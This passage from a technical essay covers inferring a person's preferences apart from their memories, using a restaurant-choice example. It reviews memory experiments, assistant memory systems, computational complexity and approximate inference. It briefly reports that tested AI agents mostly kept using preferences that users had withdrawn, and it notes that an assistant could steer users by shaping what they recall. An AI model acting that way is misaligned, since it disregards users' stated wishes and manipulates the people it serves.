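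This result is discouraging for an observer who hopes to separate memories from preferences with a few questions. The measures may have been too coarse to detect a small change, or the crash may have affected people's choices in a way neither measure captured. A simulated crash in a laboratory is also a poor substitute for living through ten years of falling share prices.

### Reminders chosen at random

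An observer usually can't see which past experience comes to mind when someone makes a choice, but can sometimes prompt the person to remember one. In *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans* (Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues, 2017), participants made 130 choices between a red slot machine and a blue one, winning or losing $5 each time. Each choice also produced a "ticket", a photograph of an everyday object unique to that choice. Between choices, the researchers sometimes showed participants a photograph and asked only whether they had seen it before.

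On average, the old photographs came from 39 choices earlier. Seeing a photograph again made people more likely to choose the blue machine next if it had come with a win on blue, and more likely to choose red if it had come with a loss on blue. The shift was about as large as the effect of an actual win or loss two or three choices earlier.

A running average can't explain this, because the photographs carried no new information about the machines. Bornstein and colleagues fitted a model in which people judge each machine by a single remembered result, and it did better than a running average for 19 of the 21 people they analysed. In the fitted model, people had on average a 44% chance of using the result that went with the photograph.

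Choosing the reminders at random makes this an experiment on the memory state. Without randomisation, an observer who saw that the woman often talked about the bad evening and rarely booked Thai couldn't tell which caused which, since people who dislike a food may also dwell on bad experiences of it. Suppose an assistant tosses a coin each Friday and, on heads, reminds her of one of her ordinary Thai dinners. The coin toss doesn't depend on her tastes, her mood or the weather, so these will be about the same on average for heads and tails. If her bookings differ between the two, the reminder must be the cause.

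Suppose she also judges a restaurant by a single remembered dinner, and a reminder makes her recall an ordinary Thai dinner instead of the bad evening 44% of the time. If she likes Thai food, an ordinary Thai dinner is worth 2 points more to her than an Italian one, so recalling it reverses her preference for that Friday. Overall, she would book Italian on 55% of the Fridays with a reminder and 88% of the others. If she prefers Italian food, an ordinary Thai dinner is worth 2 points less to her than an Italian one. She already expected that difference, so she would book Italian 88% of the time with or without a reminder. The gap between 55% and 88% would be twice its standard error after about 13 Fridays of each kind, or half a year.

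The choice of reminder matters because the observer would learn little from reminding her of the bad evening if she was already thinking about it, and the reminder could put her off Thai food if she wasn't.

The 44% used in these calculations comes from people who had good reason to remember. Bornstein and colleagues had told them that their pay would depend on a memory test at the end, and had taught them a technique for memorising the tickets, which people don't normally do with dinners. The researchers also excluded nine of the 30 people they recruited, seven of them for choosing the same machine more than 90% of the time in at least one half of the experiment. The woman's 88% is just below that cutoff.

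Reminders can also have lasting effects. Luettgau, Tempelmann and colleagues (2020), in *Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories*, had people choose repeatedly between images they had learned to associate with rewards, without showing them any results. Afterwards, people preferred the images they had chosen to others of equal value. Brain scans showed changes in how the hippocampus, a region important for memory, represented the link between image and reward, and these changes correlated with people's later preferences. If recalling a dinner and choosing a restaurant change her memories, her choice on a Friday without a reminder no longer shows what she would have done without the experiment.

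### Asking people what they remember

It would be easier to ask her, but the question has to distinguish between the two explanations. "How good would dinner be at the Thai restaurant?" doesn't, because under either explanation she expects the dinner to be 2 points worse than an Italian one. Asking investors what they expect is useful because the other unknown, their dislike of risk, isn't part of their forecast. The woman's forecast already combines taste and memory, so the observer has to ask what she remembers.

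In *Investor Memory and Biased Beliefs*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked more than 17,000 Chinese investors which period of market movement came to mind first, how their own investments had done over the last day, month, year and five years, and what returns they expected. For more than a quarter of the main sample, they could compare the answers with detailed trading records.

Investors remembered their own returns poorly, with a correlation between recalled and actual returns of 0.07 to 0.40, depending on the period. Yet recalled returns explained their expectations much better than actual returns did. Investors at the 75th percentile of recalled returns over the past year remembered gaining 9.5%, while those at the 25th remembered losing 6.5%. On average, the first group expected to earn 6.4 percentage points more over the next year than the second. In a 2025 version of the paper,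 Jiang and colleagues confirmed that recalled experiences were also reflected in investors' trades, through their beliefs.

A report that is wrong about the past can still help an observer infer a person's memory state. If the woman describes her seven Thai dinners as mostly bad, she is mistaken about the dinners, but she may be telling the observer why she stays away.

However, people assemble their answers when someone asks, and the circumstances of the moment affect the result. Jiang and colleagues model this by supposing that a person retrieves the right experience with probability $q$ and otherwise retrieves some other one, usually one that resembles the present. Her average report is then

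$$\hat r = q\,r + (1-q)\big[(1-w)\,\bar r + w\,c\big]$$

where $r$ is how good the experience really was, $\bar r$ is the average of all her experiences, $c$ is how good things are now, and $w$ is how strongly the present affects what she retrieves.

Suppose the bad evening was worth 2 out of 10, her dinners average 6.5, $q$ is 0.4 and $w$ is 0.3. If the observer asks her to rate the bad evening after a dinner worth 8, her rating will average 5.0. After a dinner worth 3, it will average 4.1.

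The survey supports this account. When the market's return was 1 percentage point higher on the day people answered, they recalled their own returns from the day before as 0.68 points higher and those from the past month as about 1 point higher. These differences remained after Jiang and colleagues controlled for the actual returns. The day's market return had no detectable effect on how people recalled their returns over the whole past year, but the past month's market return did.

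A report also describes what she recalls when asked, which may not be what she was thinking about when she booked. And optimists may simply remember their returns more fondly, in which case recall doesn't drive their expectations. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it's hard to establish cause and effect without varying people's memories at random. An observer could address this by combining the two methods, using random reminders to change what people recall and asking questions to check that it has changed.

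### Long interviews

A few questions about one restaurant might not reveal much about a person's general tastes. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how much a long conversation would add. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and their views on society. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model, told it to answer as that person would, and compared its answers with the person's own.

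The first version of this work became known for finding that simulations predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as those people repeated their own answers two weeks later. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats this figure. The revised version of the work allows a fuller comparison.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
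|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| Age, gender and other demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

On the same scale as the 85% figure, the interviews now score 87%. Always guessing the most common answer scores 75%, so much of that accuracy comes from knowing what Americans in general think. The interviews still close about half of the gap between that 75% and people's own consistency.

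Park and colleagues also repeated checks by Peng and colleagues, who had found that simulated people tend to be too much alike. A simulation based on demographics agreed with a generic one, which was given no information about the person, 75% of the time, and with the person only 61% of the time. A simulation based on interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. The simulated answers still varied less than real ones, and simulated experiments exaggerated the effects of treatments by a median factor of 4.9.

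The most important result for inferring preferences from behaviour comes from five games in which people made choices for real money, such as how much to share with someone else. Interviews didn't help predict these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for guessing the group's average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21.

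So a long interview may tell an observer a lot about what someone will say she values but little about what she will do when money is at stake. It can still help the observer understand the woman. If she spends ten minutes describing her grandmother's green curry, the observer should take more seriously the possibility that a bad memory keeps her from booking Thai. But her life story also relies on memory, so she may leave out whatever she has forgotten.

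### Signals recorded during a choice

Measurements taken while someone chooses could show what she is recalling without her having to report it. Nicholas and colleagues did this with brain scans for broad kinds of image, such as faces and scenes, but identifying the memory of one Thai dinner among seven would be much harder.

Brain signals can also help show what kind of memory people use. If an old dinner has a weight of 1% in the woman's running average, it will slightly affect her estimate of the restaurant every Friday. If she instead recalls one dinner at a time, and recalls this one with a probability of 1%, it will determine her estimate on one Friday in a hundred and have no effect on the others.

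Bornstein and colleagues compared these two possibilities using data from 20 people who each made 300 choices among four slot machines. The model that used a single remembered payoff for each machine fitted everyone's choices better than the running average did. Fourteen of the 20 had been in a brain scanner, and the same model better explained activity in two brain regions. One region tracks the value of the chosen option, and the other responds when a reward differs from what the person expected.

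This is useful for choosing a forward model, but it doesn't reveal which payoff a person was recalling on a given turn. Bornstein and colleagues couldn't observe that, so they averaged over all possible payoffs, as the joint model does. People may also differ. In *The influences and neural correlates of past and present during gambling*, Sacré, Subramanian and colleagues (2017) recorded activity in several brain structures while six people placed bets. They fitted a separate model to each person and found that earlier rounds influenced some more than others.

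Response times are much easier to collect. People usually take longer to choose between options they value about equally, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference. This could help an observer distinguish someone who cares a lot about dinner from someone who merely chooses carefully. It wouldn't break the tie between the explanations of the woman's choice, because she rates the restaurants 2 points apart under both. To separate them, her response times would have to show the extra moment it takes to recall an evening, and she may have decided long before Friday.

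Eye movements have a similar limitation. When people try to recall something, they often look towards the place where they saw it. In a laboratory where each item has its own position on a screen, their gaze can therefore suggest which item they are recalling. The woman's dinners have no positions on the booking page, so her gaze can't suggest in this way which dinner she is recalling.

### What an assistant's records contain

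AI assistants increasingly keep records of what their users say and do. An observer can learn more about a person's history from these records than from her bookings alone, but the records don't show her memory state.

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a user's history into a short list of beliefs about that user. Each entry contains a claim, its evidence, the situations where it applies, and whether the user has since changed or withdrawn it. An entry might state that someone orders oat milk, but only for one particular delivery. These entries are more careful than a list of past purchases, which might lead an assistant to assume that a birthday present for the user's sister reflects the user's own taste.

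Lu and colleagues start from a formula much like the joint model's, but their system relies on a language model trained to write suitable entries instead of calculating the formula. They tested the entries on 5,000 multiple-choice questions about how to respond to users whose preferences had sometimes changed. One of the two AI agents they used answered 44.6% correctly without any history, 53.7% with the entries, and 56.9% with the full history. The entries were about a sixtieth as long as the full history. When the agent had to write its own answers, it scored higher with the entries than with the full history.

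The agents did much worse at carrying out tasks such as ordering food or booking travel. With the entries, the same agent succeeded in all four attempts at 13.1% of 771 tasks. Even when Lu and colleagues gave it a correct profile of the user's preferences, the figure was 11.9%. The other agent did better with the profile (15.7%) than with the entries (12.8%).

They also tested whether agents would stop using a preference after the user withdrew it. In all ten test cases, the records correctly stated that the user had asked the assistant to stop using the preference. One agent complied in only one case and the other in two. When users had replaced one preference with another, both agents followed the new one in nine of ten cases. So an accurate record of what someone wants doesn't guarantee that an assistant will act on it.

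None of these tests measured whether an apparent preference was really the effect of a memory. In HabitusMem, the user's hidden state includes lasting dispositions, present circumstances and explicit constraints, but not what the user remembers. If 44 of the 50 bookings in a log were Italian, such a system could reasonably record that the woman prefers Italian food and cite the bookings as evidence. If the log also contained a complaint about the cold curry, the system might limit the claim to that restaurant. But it still could not represent the possibility that she would change her mind if she remembered the other six dinners.

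### Breaking the restaurant tie

The observer starts with a 30% probability that the woman likes Thai food. The table shows how each kind of evidence would change that probability, assuming that when the observer asks what she remembers about the Thai restaurant, she describes the bad evening 80% of the time if it has been on her mind and 20% if it hasn't.

| What the observer learns | Chance of this if she likes Thai food and remembers the bad evening | Chance if she prefers Italian and remembers nothing | Probability that she likes Thai food afterwards |
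|---|---|---|---|
| She expects a Thai dinner to be 2 points worse | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| She books the old Thai restaurant after a reminder of an ordinary dinner there | 45% | 12% | 62% |
| She describes the bad evening when asked what she remembers | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| She books a Thai restaurant after moving to a new city | 88% | 12% | 76% |
| An old log shows that she chose Thai on a Friday before the bad evening | 88% | 12% | 76% |

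An old log can be as informative as a move, because it records what she chose before the bad evening. Three Thai bookings from that time would raise the probability to 99%, provided that her tastes haven't changed since. Combining evidence also helps. If she describes the bad evening and later books a Thai restaurant in a new city, the probability reaches 93%.

The log is also the most intrusive item in the table. Nobody can know in advance which Friday will matter, so the assistant has to keep everything for years. One of the HabitusMem examples includes a user's full home address, which the assistant needs for deliveries. In another, the user asks the assistant to forget a preference for modernist architecture, and the system keeps an entry that names the preference and marks it as withdrawn. Lu and colleagues argue that an assistant needs such an entry to recognise the topic and avoid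 it. This is a reasonable way to stop an assistant from mentioning something, but most people wouldn't call it forgetting.

A reminder needs less data, but the assistant must still know about at least one ordinary dinner. Reminding her intrudes on her thoughts as well as her records, because the assistant may pick a dinner she shared with someone she would rather not think about. An assistant that can change what she recalls could also use that ability to steer her. Learning from a move requires her to link her bookings in two cities, though researchers can study migrants in general without knowing who they are.

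Brain scans are too impractical to threaten most people's privacy. Response times and eye movements are more worrying, because a phone could collect them without a user noticing, and users can't easily control what these measurements reveal. In this case, though, they would tell the observer very little about whether memories or preferences explain the person's choice.

Asking her is the least intrusive method, as long as the question is narrow. She knows what she is disclosing and can decline to answer. The method becomes more intrusive when researchers ask more or combine the answers with other data. Park and colleagues' interviews covered subjects as sensitive as arrests in the family, and Jiang and colleagues used names and dates of birth to match survey answers to trading records. An assistant booking a birthday dinner needs neither. It can ask what she remembers about the Thai restaurant,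 and look further only if her answer doesn't settle the question.

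## How hard the joint inference is to compute

The joint model adds up probabilities over every memory state the woman might have had. After seven Thai dinners, she might recall any of 128 sets of dinners, which a phone could work through almost instantly. But each extra dinner doubles the number of sets, so $n$ dinners give $2^n$ sets, and 30 dinners give about 1.07 billion.

For each set of memories, the observer has to work out what she would do. This is easy if she thinks only about tonight. If she also plans ahead, for example by trying a new restaurant in October to see whether it would suit her parents in December, the observer has to solve her planning problem separately for each set. It has to repeat all of this for every combination of tastes and recall rules it is considering.

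*Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) lists running times for calculations of this kind, which work out to 100,000 steps a second. At that speed, going through a billion memory states would take about three hours, even if each needed only one step. The calculation would take 357 years for fifty dinners and $4 \times 10^{17}$ years for a hundred. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more dinners in the same time.

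### What the hardness results show

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are slow to find. PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem has a polynomial-time solution.

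In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) studied how hard it is to plan well when actions have uncertain results. If the planner can always see the state of the world, the problem is P-complete, so it takes polynomial time but probably can't be made much faster by running many processors in parallel. If the planner sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete. They also showed that a planner with this partial view most likely can't act optimally with a modest amount of computation at each step, however much it prepares beforehand.

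The woman can't tell from the street how good the kitchen is tonight, so she sees only part of the state. An observer that assumed she planned perfectly might therefore have to solve a PSPACE-complete problem for each of a billion memory states.

But this result is about the worst cases of perfect planning, where she can't plan perfectly either. If she uses the delta rule and picks a restaurant for tonight, the observer can reproduce her reasoning with a few sums per dinner. A more realistic forward model can therefore take much less computation than an idealised one.

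Restricting a planner to simple plans doesn't necessarily make the computation easy. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers planners who see part of the state, act for a limited number of steps and use only plans with short descriptions. Finding the best such plan is complete for NP^PP, a class that lies within PSPACE and is at least as hard as NP. Even working out how well a given short plan does on average is hard. So an observer gains little by assuming that she has found the best simple rule for choosing restaurants, and much more by knowing which rule she uses.

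Inferring what someone wants is a separate problem from planning. In the supplementary material for *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues (2010) analysed three models in which an observer infers a person's goals from her actions. In the first, the person has one lasting goal. In the second, her goal can change at each step, and in the third, she pursues a series of subgoals that serve a larger one. All three models are tractable because an algorithm can work through the sequence of actions while considering only a few variables at a time, so a longer sequence requires only modestly more computation.

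The problem becomes NP-hard when a person can have any number of goals at once. Blokpoel and colleagues proved this with a puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle is to find whether any setting of some switches meets every condition on a list. Each condition involves at most three switches, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is off". They turned each switch into a goal that the person might or might not have, and each condition into an action she takes only if the condition holds. Any set of goals that explains all her actions then solves the puzzle, so a fast method for inferring goals would also solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly.

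The proof also works if the switches are memories, each recalled or not, as long as a booking can depend on any combination of three memories. The joint model adds up the probabilities of all the sets of memories. This is no easier than finding the most likely set, because in the puzzle the total is above zero only if some setting of the switches meets every condition.

More data doesn't remove the difficulty, because the problem is NP-hard whether the observer sees few actions or many. But Blokpoel and colleagues found that the problem becomes tractable if the number of goals is small, or if the likeliest explanation is nearly certain. Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable when its running time has the form

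$$f(k)\, n^c$$

where $n$ is the size of the problem, $c$ is a constant, and $k$ is a quantity such as the number of goals. The function $f$ may grow very fast, but this does no harm while $k$ stays small. If only five of the woman's 30 dinners ever come to mind, there are 32 sets to consider, not a billion. Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, used this kind of analysis to explain how people infer each other's goals so quickly.

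Some philosophers argue that imitation, teaching and social norms make people easier to interpret. Zeppi and Blokpoel asked whether such shared customs could also make the inference tractable. In their analysis, customs could help if they led people to pursue only a few goals at a time, each with few possible values. No known result shows that the inference becomes tractable when rituals only reduce the number of actions an observer sees.

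The woman's memories probably don't produce the worst case. In the proof, each action depends on its own arbitrary combination of switches, while in the psychological models memories combine in simple ways. Case-based decision theory adds them up, and the delta rule averages them. Several practical methods use this simple structure.

### Trying every combination

The most direct method lists possible tastes, memory states and recall rules, and applies Bayes' rule to every combination. The earlier table of five Italian bookings was computed this way. The method runs the forward model once for each combination, so the number of runs is the number of tastes times the number of memory states times the number of recall rules.

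This gives the exact posterior for everything on the list and works well on the small grids that Evans and colleagues used, but it quickly becomes impractical as the list grows. Topper and colleagues considered using an earlier method to infer rewards that depend on the past. That method has to compare every pair of hypotheses before it starts, and its developers had kept their list to 930, which makes about 432,000 pairs. Topper and colleagues' problems were still small grids, but they had millions of hypotheses, and comparing the trillions of pairs would have taken weeks or months.

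Enumeration also gives no probability to anything that isn't on the list. If the list omits the real cause, such as the food poisoning in Bangkok, the observer will divide all the probability among wrong explanations.

### Compressing the memory

Often the observer needs to know only how many dinners of each kind she recalls, not which ones. Suppose 25 of her 30 Thai dinners were good and five were bad, and dinners of the same kind affect her estimate equally. She can recall from 0 to 25 good ones and from 0 to 5 bad ones, so the observer has 26 × 6 = 156 possibilities to consider.

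The observer also has to allow for memories that persist from one Friday to the next. Let $K$ be the number of memory states. If this week's state depends on the past only through last week's, the observer can work forward one Friday at a time:

$$a_t(m) = P(c_t \mid \theta, m) \sum_{m'} P(m \mid m')\, a_{t-1}(m')$$

Here $a_t(m)$ is the joint probability of her first $t$ bookings and memory state $m$ on Friday $t$, and $P(m \mid m')$ is the probability of moving from state $m'$ to state $m$. Each Friday, we sum over the previous Friday's $K$ states for each of the $K$ current states, so 50 Fridays take about $50K^2$ steps. The table gives the time for one candidate set of tastes and rules, again at 100,000 steps a second.

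| What the observer assumes about her memory of 30 dinners | Memory states | Time for 50 Fridays |
|---|---|---|
| She may recall any set of dinners | 1.07 billion | 18 million years |
| She recalls at most two dinners at a time | 466 | 109 seconds |
| Only the numbers of good and bad dinners matter | 156 | 12 seconds |
| She carries a single stock, rounded to 20 levels | 20 | 0.2 seconds |
| The bad evening is either on her mind or not | 2 | 0.002 seconds |

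The single stock works like the one in Minardi and Savochkin's model of memorable consumption. A running average can take even less computation, because an observer that knows her dinners and her learning rate can calculate the one estimate she keeps for each restaurant.

Counting good and bad dinners loses information unless dinners of the same kind are interchangeable. If December reminds her of past December dinners, the observer needs separate counts for different times of year. To remind her of a good dinner, an assistant also has to identify which ones she has forgotten, which can't be determined from the counts. With only two states, the observer can represent the bad evening but not her forgetting the other dinners.

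Researchers who study animals use the same kind of compression. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume that an animal switches between a few fixed reward functions. The input is a record of where the animal went and what it did, and the method has four steps:

1. Guess the reward functions and the chances of switching between them.
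2. Work forwards and backwards through the record to find how likely each reward function is to have been active at each moment.
3. Refit each reward function, giving most weight to the moments when it was probably active, and update the chances of switching.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the fit stops improving.

With $K$ reward functions, each pass takes about $K^2$ operations per time step, plus the time needed to refit the rewards. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a five-by-five grid and on mice in a maze with 127 locations. They chose it partly because calculating a full posterior can be intractable even for problems of moderate size. The method gives one best-fitting set of rewards instead of a probability distribution over possible rewards.

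In their model, the switches depend only on the current goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal Behaviors* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWIRL, a method in which the chance of switching also depends on where the animal is, and the reward can depend on its last few locations. On 200 simulated paths of 500 steps each, only the version with both additions recovered the true rewards accurately.

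Remembering locations adds a lot of computation. As Sheng and colleagues point out, two locations in the 127-location maze make 16,129 combinations. Three would make about 2 million and four about 260 million, though most of these can't occur when each location adjoins only a few others. Ke and colleagues used two locations for their main results on the mice. Versions with three and four predicted the mice's moves better but divided the record into goals in almost the same way.

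The mouse results also show how compression can cause memories to be mistaken for preferences. The maze had a water port that gave a drink at most once every 90 seconds. When a mouse in exploring mode was already at the port, SWIRL inferred a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. Ke and colleagues find this sensible, because a mouse that has just drunk has a reason to leave. But it may leave because it has learned that no more water will come for a while. SWIRL represents what the mouse remembers about the port as part of what it wants. If the port began giving water continuously, the inferred reward would still favour leaving.

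Sheng and colleagues replace the list of past locations with a small recurrent network, which processes the record one step at a time and updates a summary of it. Calculating which of the $K$ goals is active takes about $K$ steps per moment instead of $K^2$. With three goals this saves little computation, so most of the benefit comes from dropping the list of locations. Fitting the maze data took about five minutes on a laptop's graphics card, and the model gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of about 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL.

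The method needs the whole record before it starts, so an assistant couldn't use it to follow someone's goals in real time. The researcher also has to choose the number of goals. Adding goals kept improving the predictions, but on short records of robot arms the extra goals split the behaviour into fragments that were hard to name.

The minimum number of states needed depends on the behaviour. In *Belief dynamics extraction*, Kumar, Pitkow and colleagues (2019) tested this with a simulated forager that had to decide when to press a lever on either of two boxes. Food became available at random times that the forager couldn't see, so it had to track how likely each box was to contain some. The model that best predicted its behaviour had fewer hidden states than the forager had beliefs. When they applied the model to macaques doing the same task, some groups of states matched periods when the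 animals seemed to be waiting expectantly.

This is encouraging for anyone hoping to compress a person's memory, but the states come without labels. Kumar and colleagues could compare the states they found with the simulated forager's beliefs, which they knew. Nobody has a record of the monkeys' or the woman's beliefs to make the same comparison.

### Letting a network learn what memory contains

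The observer could also learn the form of the memory from data. *Inverse Online Learning* does this for American transplant centres deciding whether to accept a donor liver for a patient. Its input is a sequence of offers, each with details of the liver and the patient, the centre's decision, and how long the patient then survived.

The method represents memory as a short list of numbers. After each offer, one network updates the list using the offer's details, the centre's decision and the outcome. A second network turns the list into weights that show how much the centre currently cares about each detail. The method adds up the weighted details to estimate how much the centre thinks this patient would gain from this liver, and a larger gain means a higher chance of acceptance. The memory network doesn't receive the current offer as input, so it has to learn beliefs that apply to any offer.

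Exact inference is impossible here, so the method trains a third network to approximate the posterior over memories. This network processes the record backwards and, at each step, combines information from later in the record with the memory from the previous step. Each pass takes time proportional to the length of the record.

The results make medical sense. In 2002, doctors began using a standard score for how ill a liver patient is. The fitted weights show that centres relied on it heavily at first and less in later years. When a centre turned down a liver and the patient did badly, the centre became less likely to turn down the next one. Given a random accepted offer and a random rejected one, the method ranked the accepted offer higher 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a deep network that did not use the centre's experience.

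That is a small gain, and better predictions don't prove that the inferred memory is right. *Inverse Online Learning* describes its output as one plausible explanation of the behaviour. The memory is also inferred for a whole centre, so changes in staff or in official guidelines could look like learning from experience.

More importantly, the method assumes that doctors choose whatever they think will help the patient survive longest, which leaves only their beliefs to infer. An observer can't assume the woman's goal in the same way, because what she wants from dinner is the main thing it is trying to learn. The method also works best with a lot of data, and a person who books one table a week produces very little.

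### Memory as a small machine

A reward machine moves between a handful of memory states in response to events. Even a small one, with three states, three kinds of event and two possible rewards at each step, can be set up in about 10 million ways.

Topper and colleagues search this space with simulated annealing. The inputs are a map of the environment, the possible reward values, the number of memory states, and records of an expert's behaviour that include the relevant events. The search begins with a random machine. At each step it changes some of the rules at random, solves the planning problem for the new machine, and checks how well the solution explains the expert's behaviour. If the new machine explains it better, the search moves to that machine. If not, the search still moves to it often at first and rarely later, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre answer.

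They tried this on three grid worlds with machines of three or four states. They examined between 1,000 and 10,000 machines in each search and kept the best result of three searches. In one test, the expert earned more for delivering strong coffee to an office than for delivering weak coffee. A new agent trained on the inferred rewards earned 2.0 points on average, compared with 1.37 for the expert, whose actions included some random error.

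The inferred machine was good enough to plan with. But the search returns only one machine, and it doesn't show whether another explains the behaviour equally well. The researchers also had to specify the number of memory states.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) presents a method that needs less information about the task. The method isn't given the events that matter, so it has to infer them together with the machine. If an agent behaves differently in the same place after two different pasts, those pasts must have left it in different memory states. Each such pair of pasts becomes a condition, and a program that solves true-or-false puzzles finds all the machines that satisfy these conditions. Blokpoel and colleagues used the same kind of puzzle to prove that inferring goals is hard, but many of the puzzles that arise in practice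 are much easier than the worst ones.

If there are $|\mathcal{S}|$ places and at most $u$ memory states, the observer is guaranteed never to need to consider pasts longer than $|\mathcal{S}|u^2$ steps. For a robot patrolling four rooms on a four-by-four grid with four memory states, that is 256 steps. The number of possible pasts grows exponentially with their length, so checking all of them up to 256 steps is infeasible, but nine steps were enough for this task.

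Even nine steps produced about 414 million pairs, so Shehab and colleagues developed a version that searches for the most informative ones. It prioritises pairs on which the remaining machines disagree, with about half on each side. If the agent behaves differently after the two pasts, the observer can rule out about half of the machines, but if it behaves the same, the method adds no condition and rules out none.

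| | All pasts, up to 9 steps | Selected pasts, up to 13 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of pasts | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Storage for the pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Total time | 2 hours | 59 minutes |
| Machines left | 36 | 36 |

The 36 remaining machines are really one machine with its states and events named in different ways, so this ambiguity does no harm.

The main obstacle in the woman's case is a lack of data. The method requires the exact probability of each action after each past, but the observer sees her make only one choice after each past and never sees that past again. Shehab and colleagues also say that a robot may need memory either to track its progress on a task or to make up for things it can't see. Their method is designed for the first use, while the woman's memory of the cold curry is an example of the second.

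### Guessing and checking

Another way to avoid checking all billion memory states is to test a sample of them. A particle filter starts with, say, 1,000 guesses about the woman, each specifying her tastes, her rules of recall and what is on her mind this Friday. After each booking, the filter weights each guess by how well it predicted the booking. It then uses these weights to draw 1,000 new guesses from the old ones, so that good guesses are copied and bad ones are dropped, and applies each guess's rules of recall to update what she remembers. Fifty Fridays take 50,000 runs of the forward model.

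The filter can fail if its initial guesses leave out the right explanation. If that explanation has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, there is only about a 10% chance that it will be among the first 1,000 guesses. If it isn't, and the filter never introduces new explanations, no number of bookings will add it.

An observer can also do most of the computation in advance. It can simulate a large number of people with known tastes and memories, and train a network to infer both from their choices. After that, analysing a real person takes a fraction of a second. But the network can be badly wrong about someone who doesn't resemble the simulated people, and its output may not show that anything is wrong.

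Both methods work better if the initial guesses are good. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) points out that most models of how people infer goals start from a short, fixed list, so they don't explain how people come up with plausible goals. Its model first proposes goals that the actions suggest, then evaluates them with Bayes' rule. This was about as accurate as exact inference over hundreds of goals, with a fraction of the computation.

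A language model could make such proposals about a person's mind. Given the woman's bookings, messages and restaurant reviews, it might suggest that a cold curry put her off, that her partner is allergic to peanuts, or that she likes to sit where she got engaged. The observer would turn each suggestion into a precise hypothesis and score it with the forward model. Testing 20 suggestions against 50 bookings takes 1,000 runs of the forward model. A language model can also propose explanations that no programmer would have listed, such as the food poisoning in Bangkok if she once mentioned it in a message.

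The language model will tend to suggest explanations that make good stories, though, and may never suggest a dull one, such as a standing reservation. If the model has already read the bookings, an observer who uses its ranking of explanations as a prior will also count the bookings twice.

For now, it seems safer to use language models to suggest hypotheses and a separate forward model to score them. HabitusMem leaves some of the scoring to the language model, but its tests don't show how close its conclusions about users came to a correct posterior. The interview-based simulations that Park and colleagues tested predicted choices with real money no better than a group average did.

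### Fast answers to tied questions

A faster method can't give the observer information that the choices don't contain. In the earlier example, the woman either likes Thai food but remembers the bad evening (30%) or prefers Italian (70%), and both explanations fit her bookings equally well. With only two hypotheses, the exact probabilities are trivial to compute, but they stay the same after any number of bookings.

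Some approximate methods hide the fact that more than one explanation is plausible. A method that searches for the single most likely explanation, like simulated annealing, should return that she prefers Italian, without showing that the alternative had a 30% chance. Networks trained to approximate a posterior often represent memory with a bell curve, which has only one peak. If the evidence supports two separate possibilities, the curve may centre on one of them or on a point in between that fits neither.

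A particle filter can even appear to break the tie. Suppose it starts with 100 guesses, 30 for the first explanation and 70 for the second. Both explanations always predict her bookings equally well, so the weights never favour either. But if the filter draws 100 new guesses at random after every booking, the numbers will drift by chance, typically by four or five guesses in the first week. One explanation will eventually disappear, after about 120 Fridays on average. The filter will then assign probability 1 to the other, even though the bookings provide no evidence for choosing between them.

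Using 1,000 guesses would delay this to about 1,200 Fridays. Drawing new guesses only when the weights become uneven would avoid it in this example. The observer could also run the original filter ten times from the start. About seven runs would end with a probability of 1 that she prefers Italian food, and about three with a probability of 1 that she likes Thai.

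## Errors from a wrong memory model, and the risk of shaping memories

Even an observer with unlimited computing power would misjudge the woman's tastes if it had the wrong model of her memory. Researchers call it misspecification when the observer's model of how a person chooses is wrong in some respect. No model of memory will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in what the observer infers she wants.

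### How much damage a small error can do

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, in the worst case, an almost perfect model of a person still leads to a large error in the inferred reward. The proof applies to choices from a continuous range, such as how much to spend on dinner. Suppose the observer has seen the woman spend £28.75, £31.40 and £40.10. Hong and colleagues imagine someone who behaves as the model predicts except at exactly those amounts, where her tastes affect her spending in a way the model leaves out. The model is almost perfect, because three exact amounts are a tiny part of the range. But those amounts are all the observer has seen, so the squared error in the inferred reward can be more than half the largest possible.

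Real people are unlikely to differ from a model in exactly the places where the observer happens to look. For the average case, Hong and colleagues proved a more encouraging result:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

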